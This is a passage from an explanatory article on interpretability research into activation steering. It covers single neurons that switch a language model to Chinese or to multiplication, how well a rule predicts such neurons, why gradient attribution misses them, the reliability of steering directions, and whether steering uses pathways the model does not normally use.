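Liu repeated the control used for the language neuron, driving ten random neurons from the same layer at matched strength. None made the model multiply, and it still added correctly, so the interventions had not broken its arithmetic.

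The two switches also differed when Liu stopped driving the neurons. The model mostly went back to adding, but it usually kept writing in Chinese. To find out why, Liu gave the model a Chinese opening without driving any neuron. It continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none when it had its usual opening. Once the model has written some Chinese, that text is enough to keep it writing in Chinese without the neuron.

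Liu also looked for neurons that would make a model answer in JSON, a structured data format, or sort a list in descending order when asked for ascending order. Neither search succeeded. Some neurons made the model open with a brace, as JSON does, but none made it produce valid JSON on most prompts. The few descending lists appeared only when the original list began with its largest number, and many unrelated neurons had the same effect.

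These failures make it less likely that every behaviour has its own switch, but they can't rule out rare switches. One search covered 1,200 neurons. If only one of Llama's 459,000 neurons could switch the format, a random sample of that size would include it about once in 380 tries. A second search for the JSON neuron covered 57,344 neurons, an eighth of the model's total, but only examined further those selected by a quick test of the first token.

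### How well does the rule predict?

Before driving 15 new neurons in five models, Liu used the rule to predict whether each one could control the behaviour. The rule was right for 11 of them. Ten of the 15 neurons could control the behaviour, so always guessing "yes" would have been right ten times. A method that is right two-thirds of the time gets at least 11 out of 15 in about 40% of such tests, so the extra correct answer is very weak evidence that the rule is better than always guessing "yes".

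Liu correctly predicted only two failures, both neurons in Gemma, which was already known to have a low ceiling. Among the 13 neurons in the other models, Liu was right about nine, while always guessing "yes" would have been right about ten. Liu predicted success for all three neurons that failed in those models. Two of them apparently failed because they were so near the end of the network that later layers had little chance to respond.

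Liu regards the predicted ceilings as the more important result. They differed from the measured values by 0.14 on average, and by about 0.07 for neurons outside the last fifth of the network. Outside Gemma, however, guessing 0.79 for every neuron would have given an average error of 0.13. The comparison is somewhat unfair because 0.79 is the best constant chosen after seeing the measured values, but it shows how little the predictions distinguish one neuron from another within ordinary models.

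The test also covered only what Liu calls safety neurons, not those for language or arithmetic. The measured switches are more convincing than the rule meant to predict them, because it is easy to check whether a model has written Chinese or multiplied two numbers. Nobody can yet use the weights to calculate the dose needed to cause a switch.

### Why gradients missed these neurons

The language neuron ranked in the bottom few percent when Liu used gradients to estimate how much each neuron affected the model's next token. The arithmetic neuron came last among 61 candidates.

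A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, whereas steering uses a large one. Suppose a behaviour appears when its score rises by 1.8. Neuron A raises the score by 20c², where c is the alignment, and neuron B raises it by 2c:

| Alignment | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.83 (ceiling) | 13.8 | 1.66 |

Ranking by the gradient at zero puts B first, since the gradient is 0 for A and 2 for B. But A changes the behaviour at an alignment of 0.3, while B can't change it before the text collapses.

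Liu argues that neurons such as A write in a direction that has little immediate effect on the output but that later layers amplify. The formula for A is a simplification, because Liu could not reliably predict the trigger from such curves. Ranking neurons by how sharply their effect curves upwards also failed as a search method.

A second problem is that ranking neurons by gradient favours those that are easy to overdrive. Neurons with long weights tend to have large gradients, because each unit of dose moves the stream further, but they also reach the point of collapse at lower doses.

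In one comparison, the 20 neurons with the highest gradients included none of four known controllers, while 19 neurons chosen by another filter included all four. The comparison may favour the other filter, because Liu generally finds controllers by contrasting activity on different prompts, without using gradients.

Liu doesn't extend the criticism to integrated gradients, which average the slope over a range of values. Averaged from 0 to 0.3, the slope for A is 6, and 6 × 0.3 gives the correct effect of 1.8. The result depends on the range, and attribution methods normally use the values that a neuron takes on real inputs. If A never goes above 0.01 on real text, these methods will correctly give it a contribution of almost nothing. An experimenter can then strongly change a model's behaviour through a neuron that has little effect on it in normal use.

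### Are directions more dependable?

Researchers have tested steering with directions on many more behaviours than steering with single neurons. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that covers 500 steering targets and compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning (further training). AxBench checks for side effects only in fluency and instruction-following. FaithSteer-BENCH, from 2026, uses a single steering strength and tests whether steering still works when conditions change and whether it leaves other abilities intact. Other studies have found that steering can make text less coherent and that its success varies from prompt to prompt.

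*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering one behaviour changes every other behaviour in its set. For each pair of steered and measured behaviours, it increases the steering strength in steps and fits a line to the measured behaviour's scores. If a direction for politeness has a slope of 0.8 for politeness and 0.4 for agreeing with the user, each gain in politeness brings half as large a gain in agreement. Superposition would produce such side effects wherever the directions for two behaviours overlap. Some directions did not reliably change even their intended behaviour, and too much steering degraded the text, as it does with single neurons.

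A direction can be easy to estimate and still steer poorly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared directions calculated from different numbers of examples with one calculated from 500. With 150 examples, the cosine between the two was above 0.95 for most datasets. The cosine is partly raised because the 150 examples were among the 500, but with pure noise this overlap would have given only about 0.55. The direction therefore reflects something stable in how the activations encode the examples, but this doesn't show what adding it to the residual stream will do.

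Directions built from sparse autoencoder features don't necessarily steer better, and Arora and colleagues note that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform them. The evidence on single neurons is still limited by the standards of the newer benchmarks. Liu checked that the steered models wrote fluent Chinese and multiplied correctly, but doesn't claim that they kept their other abilities.

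### A pathway the model does not normally use

Steering may work through a route that plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour. Makelov and colleagues raised this objection in 2023, in work on replacing activations along chosen directions, and the problem can be shown with only two units.

Suppose unit 1 is +1 after a singular subject and −1 after a plural one, but later layers don't use it. Unit 2 is 0 after either kind of subject, but raising it to 1 would make the model produce a singular verb. In normal use, neither unit affects the verb, and the model uses information about the subject from elsewhere.

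Now take the direction that gives both units equal weight. The activations are (−1, 0) for a plural subject and (1, 0) for a singular one, so their positions along this direction differ. An observer can use it to tell singular from plural. Suppose the experimenter runs a plural sentence and moves the activations along the direction until their position matches that of a singular sentence:

| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum of the two |
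|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plural sentence | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Singular sentence | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plural sentence after the change | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The change adds 1 to each unit. This raises unit 2 from its usual value of 0 to 1, and the model produces a singular verb. The direction encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, and changing activity along it is enough to change the verb. But the direction combines a signal the model does not use with a pathway that is normally inactive.

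The same thing could happen when an experimenter drives one neuron, because a neuron writes to thousands of numbers in the stream. Some of those numbers might follow the behaviour without affecting it, while others might affect it only at values that never occur naturally. For most of Liu's controlling neurons, the stream's alignment on ordinary text is close to zero, far below the value of about 0.3 at which the behaviour changes. Their usual activity on such text is therefore too weak to flip the behaviour as steering does.

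The language neuron might be more active when the model answers in Chinese without intervention. Researchers could record the neuron's activity while the model answers Chinese prompts, then raise it only to that level on English prompts. If the model switched to Chinese, that would be much better evidence that the neuron normally helps determine the language. They could also switch the neuron off on the Chinese prompts, but the model might still answer in Chinese if other mechanisms can select the language.

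The objection applies less to Arora's capital neuron because it was already active on the questions, and changing it by no more than its own activation altered the answer. Wang's learned factors also act on the neurons' existing activity, although the small gains are weak evidence of how the models normally do the task. Both effects depend on what the rest of the network is doing, much as the effect of stimulating 20 neurons in a mouse depends on how engaged the mouse is.

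Successful steering shows that the later layers can turn the altered state into the behaviour. For some behaviours, changing one unit is enough to produce such a state, as Liu's two neurons show. Steering activates abilities that the model already has, but the model may ordinarily activate them in another way.
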